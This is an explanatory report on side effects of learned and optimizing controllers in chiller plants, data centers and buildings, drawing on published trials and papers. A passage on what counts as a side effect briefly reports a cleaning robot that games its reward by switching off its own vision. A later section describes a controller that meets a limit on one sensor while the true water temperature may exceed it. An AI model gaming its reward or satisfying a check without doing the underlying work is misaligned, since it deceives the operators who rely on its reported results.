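# Side effects of AI control in industry, power grids and farming

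## Learned controllers, their objectives and their side effects

A controller is a device or program that reads sensors and repeatedly sets equipment, such as valves, fans, pumps or chargers. Controllers run factories, power stations, greenhouses and the cooling of large buildings. Many follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. Others are optimizers, which pick the action at each step that scores best on a stated objective, such as low energy use or high profit. Some optimizers learn from data how to choose these actions. An objective covers only part of what happens at a site. A program that minimizes a cooling plant's electricity use may also change how much water the plant evaporates and how often its motors start. Those quantities don't affect the program's choices unless somebody has written them into it. Such changes are the side effects of automatic control.

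### The control loop

A chiller is a refrigeration machine that cools water for a building's air conditioning. A sensor measures the temperature of the water leaving it, and the controller compares that reading with a setpoint, the target value, which might be 42°F (about 6°C). The controller runs the compressor harder if the water is too warm and eases off if it is too cold. The sensor then takes a new reading, and the loop repeats. Control is closed-loop when the system's choices go straight to the equipment, as they do here. If a program only recommends a setpoint and a person enters it, the program is advisory, and the person has a chance to catch an odd recommendation.

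Large sites run these loops in layers. Fast local controllers hold each temperature, pressure and flow at its setpoint, while a slower supervisory controller chooses the setpoints and which machines run. Learned controllers usually go in at the supervisory level. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one that Google, its laboratory DeepMind and the building-equipment company Trane tried on two chiller plants. Every five minutes it issued a set of twelve setpoints and on-off commands, and the plants' existing controllers carried them out.

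*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. The learned program overrides the supervisory rules but leaves pumps and valves to local control. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank leaves a fixed band (45 to 85°C during production), the supervisory rules take over as the fallback controller until the temperature is back within the band.

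### Rules, prediction and learning

The simplest supervisory controller is a list of fixed rules, such as starting the second chiller when the load passes a certain level. An operator can read the list and see why a machine started. But Luo and colleagues point out that it is hard to find rules that come close to the best result in all weather, because there are so many possible combinations of setpoints.

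Most local loops use PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Write $e(t)$ for the error, the gap between setpoint and measurement at time $t$. The controller's output is then

$$a(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}.$$

The first term responds to the present error. The integral adds up past errors, so a small gap that persists eventually produces a correction large enough to close it. The derivative responds to how fast the error is changing and damps overshoot. An engineer tunes the three constants $K$, usually without any model of the process, and the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) cites this ease of tuning as a reason PID still dominates process control. PID ranked first for impact in an industry survey by the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC, 2019). But a PID loop doesn't account for cost, so it will hold water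 at 42°F even on a day when 44°F would be enough and would use less electricity.

Model-predictive control does take cost into account. At each step, the controller uses a mathematical model of the plant to find the lowest-cost sequence of future actions that stays within the limits. It applies only the first action, then takes new readings and solves the problem again. Process industries have used the method since the 1980s, often to choose setpoints for PID loops, and about two-thirds of IFAC's respondents rated its impact high. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) notes that the method can guarantee that a plant stays within its limits, but only relative to the model. The guarantee may not hold for the real plant if the model is inaccurate.

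Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a function that takes in the current readings and returns an action. Training adjusts the policy according to the rewards or penalties that follow its actions, whether live, in simulation or in recorded data. According to Reiter and colleagues, engineers in practice use model-predictive control where measurements are scarce and the physics is easy to write down, and reinforcement learning where they can generate a lot of data. Buildings don't fit this division well. Luo and colleagues chose reinforcement learning because it didn't require a detailed physical model of each building, but a plant that records measurements every five minutes produces only about 300 samples a day.

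Old records were of limited use because the fixed rules had kept many settings constant for months. The first networks trained on those records often gave the same prediction whatever the action. The team got better results by training only on data from periods when the learned controller was in charge and trying different settings. The methods also overlap in practice. This controller scored up to 100,000 candidate actions at each step with networks that predicted energy use and sensor readings, which looks much like model-predictive control with a learned model. How to classify a system can also be disputed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-center cooling system as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe their own algorithm as similar to it.

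### The problem in symbols

Whatever the method, an optimizer with limits faces roughly the same problem:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad a_{\min}\le a_t\le a_{\max},\qquad \hat g_j(s_t,a_t)\le b_j .$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the plant at step $t$ as the sensors report it, $a_t$ is the action, and $\pi$ is the policy that turns one into the other. The cost $c$ is the objective, for instance the electricity used in one step. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an expected value, since weather and demand are uncertain. The first limit keeps each action within a permitted range. In the second, $\hat g_j$ is the predicted value of some later reading, such as a water temperature, and $b_j$ is the most that reading may reach. (Many authors also weight later costs less than earlier ones, or maximize a reward that is simply the negative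 of the cost.)

A program can always keep its commands within limits, because it chooses them, but whether readings stay within their limits depends on how the plant responds. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for electricity grids, where capping a generator's output is straightforward and keeping the resulting voltages and line flows within bounds is the main difficulty. Many designers put a penalty for violations into the objective, which discourages violations but doesn't rule them out. A limit on the average over a day can also be met even if the reading is out of bounds for several minutes. Luo and colleagues added a safety margin by training several networks on the same task and rejecting an action if the average prediction plus a multiple of the networks' disagreement exceeded $b_j$.

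Someone still has to write down the limits, and the two chiller plants needed 59 on actions and 24 on readings. Facility managers could tell at once whether a situation broke a rule, but they had never had to list all their rules in advance, let alone in mathematical form. Some combinations of limits left the program with no permitted action, and others forbade things that the old controller did routinely. The team found the conflicts when the program produced no action, and found the needless bans by regularly comparing its decisions with the old controller's. They spent a lot of time correcting the list with Trane. A forgotten limit blocks nothing, so it would not show up as a missing or forbidden action.

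Side effects can arise when a quantity at the site doesn't count toward $c$. The optimizer will then give up any amount of it for the smallest reduction in $c$, stopping only at the limit $b_j$ if there is one.

### Two fans at half speed

Under ideal conditions, the air a fan moves is proportional to its speed, while the power it draws is proportional to the cube of its speed. ENERGY STAR's *Replace Standard Fans with Variable Speed Fans*, an advice page from the US government's energy-efficiency program, applies this to computer rooms, where two cooling units at half speed use a quarter of the fan energy of one unit at full speed.

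Suppose one fan draws 8 kW at full speed. At half speed it draws $8\times(1/2)^3 = 1$ kW, so two fans at half speed move the same amount of air and draw 2 kW in total. Over 1,000 hours, using two fans at half speed instead of one at full speed cuts electricity use from 8,000 to 2,000 kWh but raises total fan running hours from 1,000 to 2,000.

Suppose electricity costs $p$ per kWh and each hour a fan runs costs $w$ in wear. One fan at full speed costs $8p + w$ per hour, and two at half speed cost $2p + 2w$. The pair is cheaper only if $w < 6p$, which at 10 cents per kWh means wear of less than 60 cents an hour. If wear costs a dollar an hour, the single fan costs $1.80 an hour and the pair costs $2.20. An optimizer whose objective contains only electricity still runs both fans. The power bill falls by 60 cents an hour, but the owner is 40 cents an hour worse off. More data or a more accurate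 model of electricity use would not help, because the pair does use less electricity.

The cube rule assumes constant efficiency, which real fans do not always have. The quarter-power result also requires each fan to have its own air path, because two fans sharing a duct still have to overcome the whole resistance of that duct. Wear does not always depend on running hours either. If a bearing's life depends on revolutions, two fans at half speed cause no more total wear than one at full speed, because the total number of revolutions is the same. ENERGY STAR also warns that slower fans can let water condense and freeze on the cooling coils, which, like wear, an electricity meter does not register.

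Designers can limit wear on equipment through the controller's objective or through fixed rules. Luo and colleagues allowed chillers to switch on or off no more than once every two hours. They also didn't let the learned system choose the order in which the chillers take turns, because evening out running time takes weeks of planning. In Darmstadt the reward included a penalty for start-ups, and a rule made each combined heat and power unit (an engine that supplies both heat and electricity) run for at least three hours once started, a figure based on the manufacturer's minimum average. In simulation the units' average run still fell from 15.6 hours under the old rules to 4.4 under the learned controller, far closer to the minimum. On the real network the difference almost disappeared, at 10.8 hours against 11.2.

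### What counts as a side effect

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper on accidents in machine learning, gives the usual definition of a side effect. A designer writes an objective for one task in a large environment and leaves out the rest, so the objective "implicitly expresses indifference" to things that may be harmful to change. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but listing everything else the robot could break may not be feasible. Penalizing change in general is also difficult, because it is hard to define what counts as change. Amodei, Olah and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing state of things tends to reflect what people want. They allow that some are harmless and that nobody needs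 to prevent an effect everyone likes.

The paper bases its argument on imagined robots and reports no measurements from a plant. It mentions machines that control industrial processes as systems whose harms people may be unable to correct or oversee. Under the paper's definition, a side effect of such a machine is a change in the world that it causes by pursuing its objective, but that the objective does not account for and the designers did not intend.

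That leaves out several things that can look similar from the plant floor. One is a malfunction, in which some part fails to work as designed. Luo and colleagues found sensors that had drifted or stuck on one value and data in the wrong units, any of which could lead to bad control. The problem with the two fans can arise even when every sensor and line of code is correct. A gamed reward is also different, because the controller gets a high score without doing the work that the score is meant to measure. The cleaning robot in Amodei and colleagues' paper, for example, switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess. The two fans, by contrast, do deliver the air and save the power.

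Side effects are hardest to distinguish from known trade-offs. If a manager works through the fan arithmetic, decides that cheaper electricity is worth earlier repairs and signs off on it, the extra wear is a trade-off. A side effect also becomes a trade-off when operators notice it and then tolerate it. The bearings end up in the same condition either way, so telling the cases apart takes evidence about what people knew and decided, such as design papers, permits and meeting notes.

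Other side effects appear only outside the individual machine. The rebound effect is extra use of a resource or machine because efficiency made it cheaper to use. Herding occurs when many separate optimizers act at the same moment because they respond to the same signal. Optimizers can also worsen one another's results without acting at the same time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes an online advertising test at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, in which a learned bidding program raised purchases per unit of cost by 35% for ten advertisers who used different keywords. With the same program, the gain was 6% among a thousand advertisers competing with each other, and 13% when each bidder's reward also included the total for everyone.

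### Four grades of evidence

The evidence for claims about these systems varies widely, so this report uses four labels for their effects. An effect is *measured in operation* if the evidence comes from meters or records at a site in ordinary use, and *measured in a trial* if it comes from a planned comparison of controllers on real equipment. An effect is *simulated* if the evidence comes from a computer model, and *inferred from mechanism* if physics or engineering implies the effect but no measurement supports it.

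Records from ordinary use cover long periods and real conditions, but they make it hard to separate the controller's effect from other changes over the same period, such as in the weather or the number of customers. Trials deal with that problem but are short. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the learned controller and the old one for three months at each site, discarded the two hours after every handover, and compared hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. They found energy savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. These results call for some caution because the companies that built the system ran the test, although they had also tuned the old controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat.

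Simulated results need the most careful reading, because much of the research is never tested on real systems. The Darmstadt team calibrated its simulation against measurements from the plant, to within about 6% on energy. It then compared its learned controller with the old rules over 90 simulated days, followed by three days on the real network.

| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned | Real plant: rules | Real plant: learned |
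|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (euro cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the learned controller did better on every measure. On the real network, it kept only a small advantage in emissions, cost slightly more to run and let the water temperature fall much further below target. The test lasted only three days and the starting temperatures differed between runs, so the exact differences deserve little weight. They are still a good reason not to treat simulated savings as a forecast. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, adds that simplified assumptions about load and occupancy are known to exaggerate simulated results, and that evidence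 from real deployments has not kept up with the development of algorithms.

Each grade applies to a single claim, so one system can have several grades. The energy savings at the two chiller plants were measured in a trial. Three months of energy readings cannot show whether the new operating pattern shortens a chiller's life, so for now any answer has to be inferred from how chillers work.

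## Cooling data centers and large buildings

### Google's controller, 2016 to 2018

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, which a data center has to remove day and night. Google (2016) announced that machine learning from DeepMind had cut the energy it used for cooling by up to 40%. The system behind that figure recommended settings, which operators checked and applied. The 40% was a maximum reported by the company that built the system. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Lazic and colleagues criticized the claim in 2018 for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

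According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), operators learned some new practices from the AI's advice, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but following the advice took too much effort and supervision. Spreading the load is like running two fans at half speed instead of one at full speed, which saves energy but adds running hours. The paper reports the energy savings but gives no figures for running hours or repairs, so any extra wear at Google's sites is inferred from how the equipment runs.

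By August 2018 Google had removed the manual step at several data centers. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud receive readings from thousands of sensors and predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The program picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that meet its safety limits. The data center's local control system then checks these settings against its own limits and applies them.

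Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

1. The program estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
2. Two layers verify the chosen action, one against limits that operators wrote for the program and one against limits in the local control system.
3. The cloud program and the plant stay in constant communication.
4. Software continuously monitors whether the program is breaking any limits.
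5. If it does break one, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state.
6. These switches are smooth, so that settings don't jump.
7. Conventional rules serve as the fallback controller.
8. Operators can override the program at any time.

Several of these safeguards depend on someone having listed the right limits. If the program steadily worsened a quantity with no listed limit, the verification layers would pass its actions and the automatic switch would never trigger. An operator could still step in, but only after noticing the change and judging it to be a problem.

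That judgment is hard to make because some of the savings come from odd settings. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) reports that during a tornado watch at a Midwestern site, the system changed the cooling plant's settings in a way that operators found counterintuitive. On closer inspection, the change was the right one for saving energy in those conditions. An operator might reasonably care more about spare cooling capacity during a tornado watch, however. The system also surprised one of Google's operators by using winter weather to make colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

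Google kept the program within a narrower operating range than it could have used. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some savings for safety and reliability, and they planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Even so, the improvement over past performance grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. They measured performance in kilowatts of power per ton of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kW of heat removed).

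The 30% saving was measured in operation against the sites' own history. Gamble and Gao plot a trailing twelve-month figure, which evens out the seasons but can't separate the program's effect from repairs, new equipment or changes in server load since the baseline period. They credit the growth in savings to more training data, which rose from roughly 12 million to over 80 million examples over the same months, but this correlation doesn't establish the cause. The 30% is an average and the earlier 40% is a maximum, so they don't show that direct control saved less than advice did.

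Whether this system uses reinforcement learning is disputed because documentation is missing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* would count it if a public primary source showed that it was a reinforcement-learning controller rather than a predictive one. Gamble and Gao describe networks that predict the results of candidate actions and a program that picks the best one, a description that fits both reinforcement learning and predictive control. The label makes little difference to side effects, because either kind of program would ignore anything left out of its objective and limits.

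### The Trane trials step by step

Luo and colleagues adapted Google's algorithm for two chiller plants they ran with Trane, and published much more detail about it. One plant cools several buildings on a university campus. The other serves a building with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Cooling demand in these buildings changes with the number of people inside, while a data center's is fairly steady. The new controller also had to coordinate several chillers.

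Each plant has two water loops. One carries cold water to the building and brings it back warmer. The other carries heat from the chillers to outdoor cooling towers, which release it by evaporation.

Every five minutes, the controller uses 50 readings, which the team selected from 176, to set twelve commands. Even with only four possible values for each adjustable setting, there would be about ten million combinations. The limits on commands reduce these to around 100,000. Most of the remaining combinations are close to the current settings, for fine adjustment, and a few are further away.

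Ten neural networks then score the candidates. They have the same design, but each starts from different random weights and receives the training data in a different order. They tend to agree about situations that are common in the data and to disagree about rare ones. Each predicts the plant's energy use and the 24 limited readings over the next 15 minutes. Write $\bar g_j(a)$ for the average prediction of reading $j$ under command $a$, and $\sigma_j(a)$ for the standard deviation among the ten networks. If the reading has an upper limit $b_j$, the command stays in the running only if

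$$\bar g_j(a)+\sigma_j(a)\le b_j .$$

Suppose the limit on a water temperature is 45°F and the networks' average prediction is 44.6°F. If the standard deviation is 0.3°F, adding it to the average gives 44.9°F, and the program accepts the command. If the standard deviation is 0.6°F, the sum is 45.2°F, and the program rejects the command even though the average prediction is below the limit.

Among the remaining commands, the program usually picks the one with the lowest $\bar E(a)+\sigma_E(a)$, the predicted energy use plus the networks' disagreement about it. In 5% of cases, it explores by drawing a command at random, favoring low values of $\bar E(a)-\sigma_E(a)$, so disagreement makes a command more likely to be chosen. Trying such commands produces data about settings that the old rules never used. Exploratory commands must pass the same filter on readings, and any energy they waste counts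 against the controller in the trial.

The margin protects against uncertainty that shows up as disagreement among the ten networks, but much less against an error they all share. If a sensor reads two degrees low throughout the training data, ten networks can agree closely on a prediction that is two degrees off.

The old control rules stayed in place as a fallback. An operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept the program's commands, and the building's own control system could still modify an unsafe command. Control returned to the old rules automatically if the program broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted command. Google or Trane could also switch the program off, and Trane then had to flip the switch again by hand to restart it.

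The 9% and 13% savings were larger in cool weather and at low cooling load. Luo and colleagues suggest that equipment running near full capacity leaves fewer choices to improve. The trials covered three months of mostly transitional weather, so these figures may not hold for a whole year. Savings also grew during the trials, possibly because the networks had more data, but the team's software fixes and the autumn weather may also have contributed.

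Some of the savings came from shifting work from the chillers to the cooling towers. The old rules kept a fixed temperature target for the water returning from the towers. The learned controller often set a lower target, which increased the towers' electricity use but reduced the chillers' by more. The objective included the electricity used by both, so it accounted for this trade-off, but it left out the water that evaporates from the towers.

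The objective also covered only the chiller plant. If the plant sends out warmer water, the fans that blow air over the cooling coils elsewhere in the building may have to run faster to deliver the same cooling. The 9% and 13% figures would not include any such increase, which is inferred from how cooling systems work and could be small. The finding that occupants were as comfortable as before is similarly based on how often readings stayed within the managers' limits, which was most of the time and about as often as under the old rules.

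### Writing the limits down

The 59 limits on commands and 24 on readings came from the facility managers, Trane and Google's earlier experience. Some were as simple as a chiller setpoint of no more than 42°F. One of the limits on readings looked like this:

$$t_1\le\min\!\Big(h_3,\;3+\max\!\Big(h_1,\;\min\!\Big(l_1,\;l_1+\tfrac{h_1-l_1}{h_2-l_2}(o_1-l_2)\Big)\Big)\Big).$$

Here $t_1$ is a measured temperature, and the other symbols are either measurements or values that managers chose and could change. If $h_1$ is below $l_1$, the formula gives a ceiling that falls from $l_1$ to $h_1$ as $o_1$ rises from $l_2$ to $h_2$. It then adds three degrees and caps the result at $h_3$. If $o_1$ were the outdoor temperature, a manager might express this as "the water can be a bit warmer on cool days." People who had run a plant for years had never needed to say exactly how much warmer, or between which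 outdoor temperatures.

Managers also found it hard to quantify how bad a violation was. Small violations of the limits on readings were acceptable, which suggests penalizing the controller for each one, but the team couldn't get specific penalty values from the people who knew the plant. The team couldn't impose absolute limits on future readings either, because nobody can guarantee the weather. As a compromise, the team used the filter described above, which keeps readings within bounds as long as the networks' predictions are right. Where the predictions were wrong, the team made further adjustments by hand.

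A rule can also be simple to write but hard to plan for, such as the two-hour minimum between chiller switches. Before turning off one of three chillers, the controller would have to predict whether the other two could carry the load for the next two hours, but its networks' predictions covered only the next 15 minutes. The team therefore wrote rules for the number of chillers, based on engineering knowledge and past records, and used the networks to set everything else. As a result, the trials provide little evidence of how a learned controller would decide when to start and stop chillers, one of the decisions that affect the machines most.

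Some limits on readings were so tight that they were violated under the old rules as well as under the learned controller. A count of violations is therefore hard to interpret, because a violation could mean either that the controller had mispredicted the plant or that someone had set a limit the plant had never stayed within. A large enough violation would also end the learned controller's turn. The team and Trane loosened these limits together.

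Missing limits are harder to find than overly strict ones. The old rules held many settings constant, which may have kept the system within limits that nobody knew about. When a new controller varies one of those settings, the quantities that depend on it change too, including any that nobody is monitoring. The team's regular comparisons with the old rules could reveal this, but a controller that saves 13% differs from the old rules in many ways, and someone has to recognize which differences are harmful.

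### Two thermometers and one limit

Luo and colleagues describe a controller that worked around a mismatch between sensors. A master sensor measured the temperature of the cold water leaving the plant, where the limit was 45°F. Each chiller also used its own sensor to hold its setpoint. One chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the master, so with a setpoint of 45°F, the chiller cooled the water until the master showed 43°F.

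The controller's goal was to make the water as warm as the limit allowed. It had learned from the data how the master sensor's reading responded to the setpoint, and it chose a setpoint of 47°F. The master sensor then read exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement the controller discovered, and it may well have been, depending on which sensor was right.

| | If the master sensor is right | If the chiller's sensor is right |
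|---|---|---|
| True water temperature at a 45°F setpoint | 43°F | 45°F |
| True water temperature at a 47°F setpoint | 45°F | 47°F |
| Master reading at a 47°F setpoint | 45°F | 45°F |

If the master sensor is right, the old setpoint was overcooling the water by two degrees, and the controller stopped the waste without breaking any limit. If the chiller's sensor is right, the water is two degrees warmer than the managers meant to allow, even though every record shows that the limit held. The controller would act the same way in both cases because its limit applies to a sensor reading and it doesn't receive the true temperature.

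The second case would be a side effect. Warmer water removes less moisture from the air, so the building might become more humid, though this is inferred from how cooling works. The energy savings in the trial would look the same or better.

Some evidence supports the favorable interpretation. When only one chiller runs, its own sensor and the sensor in the shared pipe should nearly agree, and Luo and colleagues plotted the two against each other. The chiller sensors' readings jumped when someone recalibrated them, so chiller sensors at the site did drift, but this doesn't show which sensor was off in the 47°F example. The two sensors also sit at slightly different places in the pipes, so their readings could differ a little even if both were accurate.

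Plant operators could use a separate calibrated thermometer to find out which reading is wrong. They could also compare the chillers. If only one disagrees with the master, the fault is probably in that chiller. If all of them differ from the master by the same two degrees, the fault is more likely in the master.

Fixed setpoints are also vulnerable to sensor errors. The old rules relied on the chiller's sensor, and if it had drifted the other way, they would have sent out water that was too warm. The learned controller made the plant depend instead on the master sensor, which defined the limit, and ran as close to that limit as its margin allowed. An error in the master sensor would then pass straight into the water temperature. Repairs add another risk, because if a technician corrects the chiller's sensor overnight, a 47°F setpoint will produce 47°F water until the networks learn the new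 relationship. The master sensor, if accurate, would at least show that the water was over the limit.

### Learning from old records in China

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) at Tsinghua University dealt with the shortage of data differently. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a controller entirely on old operating records, without a simulator or experiments on the live site. The controller then ran in two server rooms of a large commercial data center that hosts a Chinese video-sharing website. Each room has 10 or 11 air-cooling units, which blow air over coils of cold water and into the aisles between the servers. PID loops had controlled each unit separately, whereas the learned controller coordinated the fan speeds and water valves of all the units.

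The reward shows what the controller was trying to do:

$$r=r_0-\beta_1\sum_m f_m^3-\beta_2\sum_n \ln\!\big(1+e^{T_n-\rho_T}\big)-\beta_3\sum_m o_m-\beta_4\sum_m \ln\!\big(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\big).$$

The constant $r_0$ only keeps the reward positive. For each unit $m$, $f_m$ is the fan speed, cubed to represent fan power, and $o_m$ is how far the valve is open. $T_n$ is the temperature at sensor $n$ in the cold aisles, and $L_m$ is the temperature of the air leaving unit $m$. Each temperature has a threshold $\rho$. With temperatures in degrees, the logarithm is about 0.05 when a reading is three degrees below its threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 3.05 at three degrees above. The penalty therefore starts to rise before a reading reaches its threshold, but the formula does not prevent the reading from exceeding it.

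The reward also had no term for humidity, though humidity was one of the controller's inputs, or for the wear from adjusting fans and valves. It included chiller and pump electricity only through the valve term, as a rough stand-in. The weights $\beta$ came from the records as well. Zhan and colleagues set each weight to one divided by the average size of its term, so that all four terms would have a similar scale. The balance between fan power and valve opening therefore reflects how the site used to run, not what either one costs.

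The data center's operator added limits of its own. It let the team control only four units per room at first, then six, and finally all of them. The software also averaged each command with the previous four, so settings changed gradually. The target for the cold aisles was 25°C.

Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14 to 21% and no safety violations in more than 2,000 hours of trials at a working site in 2024. The team included staff of Global Data Solutions, which helped fund the work. The savings are reductions in the ratio of the air units' electricity use to the servers'. In the first room, that ratio fell from about 4.4% under the PID loops to 3.4% at best, a saving of roughly 5 kW in a room whose servers drew more than 550 kW. The team estimates that cooling typically takes 30 to 40% of a large data center's energy, so the ratio excludes most of the cooling system.

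The highest savings, 20 and 21%, are less reliable because they compare results from late October and November with a PID baseline from two days in early May. Comparisons within the same week in May gave savings of 14 to 18%. A longer test supports the finding that the learned controller saves energy. The learned controller ran four units for 14 days in June, then the PID loops ran them for the next 14, and the learned controller used less energy at every level of server load.

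The AI controller saved energy by slowing the fans and opening the water valves a little further, which could make the chillers and pumps that supply the water work harder. Zhan and colleagues checked for this in two before-and-after comparisons and found no noticeable change in the speed of the water pumps or the temperature of the incoming water. However, the check covered only a couple of days in each room and did not measure the chillers' electricity use. An extra kilowatt or two from one room would also be easy to miss in a plant that serves a large data center.

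The learned controller also adjusted all four fans in that comparison throughout, whereas under the PID loops several had stayed at almost the same speed for long periods. The idea that these extra adjustments wear out parts is at most an inference from how the equipment works, and the PID loops also made abrupt adjustments for a time.

Tests on a small rig with 22 servers show how much can depend on the learning method. The team set a stricter limit of 22°C and ran each controller for six hours at a time. Two other learning methods cut energy use but let the cold aisle get too warm. The team's own controller stayed within the limit, even when they multiplied the weight on cold-aisle temperature by five or ten. Those changes barely affected its energy use. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* describes other work in which a controller first learned to imitate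 safe operation and a separate step then corrected its unsafe commands. This approach reduced overheating much more than adjusting the reward did.

### Savings that a neighbor pays for

The trials with Trane counted the energy used by the chiller plant but not the air side, while the Chinese trials counted the air units but not the plant. Measuring only part of a building's energy use can show savings that don't exist. For example, a program that controls the heating in one conference room might let the room cool down when it is empty. Heat then flows in from the surrounding rooms, and their heaters use more energy to make up for it, but the conference room's figures show only the reduction.

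Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, worked out the size of the error. Suppose the controlled room is $x$ degrees cooler than it would otherwise be. Write $\alpha_{\text{out}}$ for the heat that passes between the room and the outdoors per degree of difference, and $\alpha_{\text{in}}$ for the same quantity between the room and its neighbors. The room loses $\alpha_{\text{out}}x$ less heat to the outdoors, which is a real saving. It also takes in $\alpha_{\text{in}}x$ more heat from its neighbors, and their heaters have to replace that. The room's heater appears to save the sum of the two. If heat costs the same everywhere and its price changes slowly, the error as a share of the true savings is

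$$\frac{\text{apparent savings}-\text{true savings}}{\text{true savings}}=\frac{\alpha_{\text{in}}}{\alpha_{\text{out}}}.$$

For a room with no outside walls, $\alpha_{\text{out}}$ is zero and none of the apparent savings are real. The derivation assumes that neighboring rooms stay at their usual temperatures and that heat flow is proportional to temperature difference.

In a second paper, *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates*, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) simulated a two-story house in Indiana over a 90-day heating season. Model-predictive control ran the first floor to minimize its electricity cost, and an ordinary thermostat held the second floor at 21°C. For each degree the first floor cooled, it lost 0.17 kW less heat to the outdoors and drew 0.32 kW more from the second floor.

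| Heating and electricity price | Apparent savings, first floor | True savings, whole house | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pump, price varies by time of day | $103 | $62 | 65% |
| Heat pump, flat price | $83 | $29 | 185% |
| Electric resistance, price varies by time of day | $281 | $163 | 72% |
| Electric resistance, flat price | $230 | $79 | 190% |

The overstatement was smaller when prices varied because the controller then saved much of the money by heating the floor in cheap hours and relying on the stored heat in expensive ones. With a flat price, it saved almost entirely by keeping the floor cooler, and the overstatement came close to the ratio in the formula, 190%.

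The extra heating upstairs counts as a side effect because the objective included only the first floor's bill. These results are simulated, but the same problem affects trials in real buildings. In their first paper, Khabbazi and Kircher cite an earlier review of 80 papers on field demonstrations in commercial buildings. In 46 of them, the researchers controlled only part of a building, and none of those 46 explicitly accounted for heat from adjacent rooms when reporting savings. Researchers knew about the problem in the early 1990s, and some later solved it by controlling the whole building.

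### Later trials and reported failures

Trials of new systems continue, but published results from full-scale sites are still scarce. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) says the use of reinforcement learning in production-scale data centers is at an early stage. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reports that the two Japanese companies were due to begin a trial in July 2026 of a system that predicts server temperatures and adjusts the cooling to match. They plan to sell the system commercially. Cost is one obstacle to using advanced control in offices and other commercial buildings. *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024) calls the field fragile, notes that its demonstrations were custom-built for each site, and argues that researchers need to measure what deployment costs as well as what it saves.

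*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) reports that a learned controller at an Australian university ran chillers below their minimum part load, the smallest share of full capacity at which they are supposed to operate, more often than the old rules did. These episodes were short and occurred when the campus needed less than 300 kW of cooling. They could not be detected from average efficiency alone, which rose from 8.03 units of cooling per unit of electricity under the rules to 8.81 under the learned controller.

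Ordinary software faults can also stop an advanced controller. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in a commercial test building where failures often came from communication errors between programs rather than from the control algorithms. This is a reason to keep a fallback controller even when the learned one works well.

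Their own trial took place in a much smaller setting, an occupied house in Indiana, but it compared two methods on the same heat pump for a month each. Model-predictive control used 18.1% less energy than a constant setpoint, and reinforcement learning used 20.9% less. The uncertainty ranges were wide (4.4 to 30.9% and 2.6 to 38.3%), so the trial doesn't show that one method saved more than the other. The team estimated that setting up the reinforcement learning controller in another house would take about two days of control engineering, compared with five for model-predictive control.

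The occupants reported discomfort three times under reinforcement learning, once soon after it started and twice around the middle of the month, while comfort under model-predictive control remained acceptable. The learned controller kept the house cooler, especially while it was still adapting, even though its objective penalized straying from the desired temperature. A cooler house loses less heat, so some of the 20.9% probably came from the lower temperature rather than better control.

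## Electricity saved and water evaporated in data-center cooling

The objectives of the Google and Trane controllers included electricity use but not the water that cooling towers evaporate, so a controller like these might save electricity by using more water. Whether it can depends mostly on which decisions the designers leave to it.

### Evaporative and dry cooling

In an open cooling tower, warm water from the plant falls through a stream of outdoor air. Some of it evaporates, which cools the rest, and the cooled water returns to the plant. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators regularly drain some of the water and top up the tower. A dry cooler works more like a car radiator, with fans blowing outdoor air over sealed coils, so nothing evaporates. Some dry coolers also spray water into the incoming air on hot days, which engineers call adiabatic assistance.

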